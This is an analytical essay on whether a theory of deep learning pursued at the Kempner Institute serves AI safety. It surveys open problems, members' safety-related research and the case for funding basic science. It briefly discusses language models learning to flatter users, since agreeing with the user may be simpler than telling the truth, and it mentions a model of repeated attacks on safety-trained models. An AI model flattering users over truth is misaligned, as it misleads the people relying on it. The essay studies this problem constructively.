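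The paper nearly concedes the point. It divides the study of neural networks into a physics, a biology and a psychology, and puts a model's personality and goals under psychology. It places learning mechanics furthest from psychology, with interpretability in between. In the Imbue interview, Simon defended work at the lowest level by comparing it to physics. He said it is very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. The comparison supports the theory as a foundation, but it also suggests that many layers of explanation might separate the theory from a disposition such as honesty.

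### Open problems that bear on dispositions

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory of learning to solve in the next decade. They don't mention safety in any of the ten, but two are more relevant to it than the paper points out.

One question is whether deep networks tend to learn the least complex function among those with low loss. If researchers could define and measure the right kind of complexity, they might be able to predict which of two rules a network would learn when both fit the data. The network could learn the unwanted rule. "Agree with the user" may well be simpler than "tell the truth", because the user's opinion is in the prompt and the truth often isn't. So far, researchers have characterized this tendency precisely only in very specific settings, and the prediction depends on which measure of complexity they choose, as in the previous section's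 example with two cues.

The other problem is whether large models trained differently end up with similar internal representations. If they do, a method for detecting dishonesty in one model might work on the next with little change. Simon and colleagues see evidence of a trend towards similarity but warn that the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity. Even if two models had the same representations of the truth and of the user's opinion, they could differ in which one they act on.

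### Safety research elsewhere in the institute

The Kempner Institute groups the research in its 2025 annual report under new AI methods, the science of AI, and AI and the brain. Safety isn't a separate theme, and "alignment" often refers to the match between models and brains, as in a comparison of 224 vision networks with brain activity. Some papers in the report's bibliography use the word in the AI sense. Jennifer Hu, Tomer Ullman and a co-author found that alignment training makes language models' answers less conceptually diverse, which is a drawback of alignment rather than a method for achieving it.

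Several members work more directly on safety than the scaling theorists do. Hadas Orgad, a research fellow, studies the internal mechanisms behind hallucinations, bias, privacy violations and unsafe outputs, and develops ways to correct them. Her long-term aim is AI that people can understand, trust and steer. Her profile describes this research but doesn't give results.

Kianté Brantley, one of the institute's core faculty, describes his focus as the misalignment of systems built on large pretrained models, and he studies algorithms that learn from feedback. The achievements in his profile mostly concern efficiency. One group of methods saves a lot of memory by removing the need for a value network, an extra network that estimates future reward. Another, called REFUEL, trains models on human feedback over several turns of conversation and lets small models outperform much larger ones. Developers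 use this kind of feedback to shape how assistants behave, so better methods could help with alignment, but they could equally make a model better at pleasing a rater who is wrong.

The annual report's profile of Boaz Barak is less complete. It covers the foundations of machine learning and how performance depends on resources such as data and compute, but does not mention safety. Barak also co-authored OpenAI's 2024 paper on deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer, and taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in 2025.

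Other relevant work at the institute includes two papers on military AI co-written by Kanaka Rajan, who mainly studies the brain, one on the dangers of autonomous weapons and one on the need for regulation informed by technical knowledge. Pehlevan has co-written papers on making networks harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Those papers and his group's model of repeated attacks on safety-trained language models are his work most closely related to safety.

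Saphra's work comes closest to addressing how dispositions generalize. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, she and her co-authors trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial task that several rules could solve. They showed that the models' attention patterns on familiar inputs helped predict which rule the models would apply to unfamiliar ones. This method requires a trained model, whereas a theory of training would allow predictions before training. A developer could still use such a method before releasing an assistant, but the evidence so far comes from small models and a task in which the researchers knew the possible rules.

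None of this depends on the theory of scaling. The institute can fairly say that some of its members do safety research, but their work doesn't make the scaling laws safety research. The work of Tanaka's separate alignment group doesn't either, even though Tanaka has written papers with Kempner researchers.

### The argument from basic science

The theory doesn't need a safety benefit to be worth pursuing. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a science of thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engines. They expect a theory of deep learning to teach people something about intelligence in general, including their own. They also cite earlier writers, most recently Stella Biderman and co-authors in 2026, who describe machine learning as trial and error that researchers could make more systematic. On this view, asking each project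 to name its applications in advance would rule out some of the most useful science.

Their advice to young researchers supports the same view. They warn against adding an engineering benefit to a scientific paper to make it seem relevant, because this usually dilutes the science without affecting practice. The same advice would be just as sensible for safety. A theorist who has solved a model of linear regression gains little from a closing sentence about misaligned AI, and a reader who takes the sentence seriously may overestimate what the model can do.

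The objection is that the argument from basic science supports almost any research on deep learning, including work on a faster optimizer, a better image generator or a theory of why large models are more capable. So it gives a funder with money for safety no reason to choose scaling theory over Orgad's work or a direct study of flattery. Thermodynamics also helped engineers build more powerful engines. Similarly, the theory of training has already made training more efficient in experiments, but its benefits for safety still depend on steps that nobody has taken.

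I find the objection convincing about safety funding but not about the science.

Universities and general science funders can support the theory for its scientific value, but a funder with a safety budget can reasonably ask for a link to safety that an experiment could disprove. For interpretability, theorists could derive a condition under which a feature stops corresponding to a single direction, then check whether researchers' tools miss that feature in a real model when the condition holds. For data attribution, they could predict which training examples cause an assistant's flattery, then retrain the model without them and see whether it still flatters.
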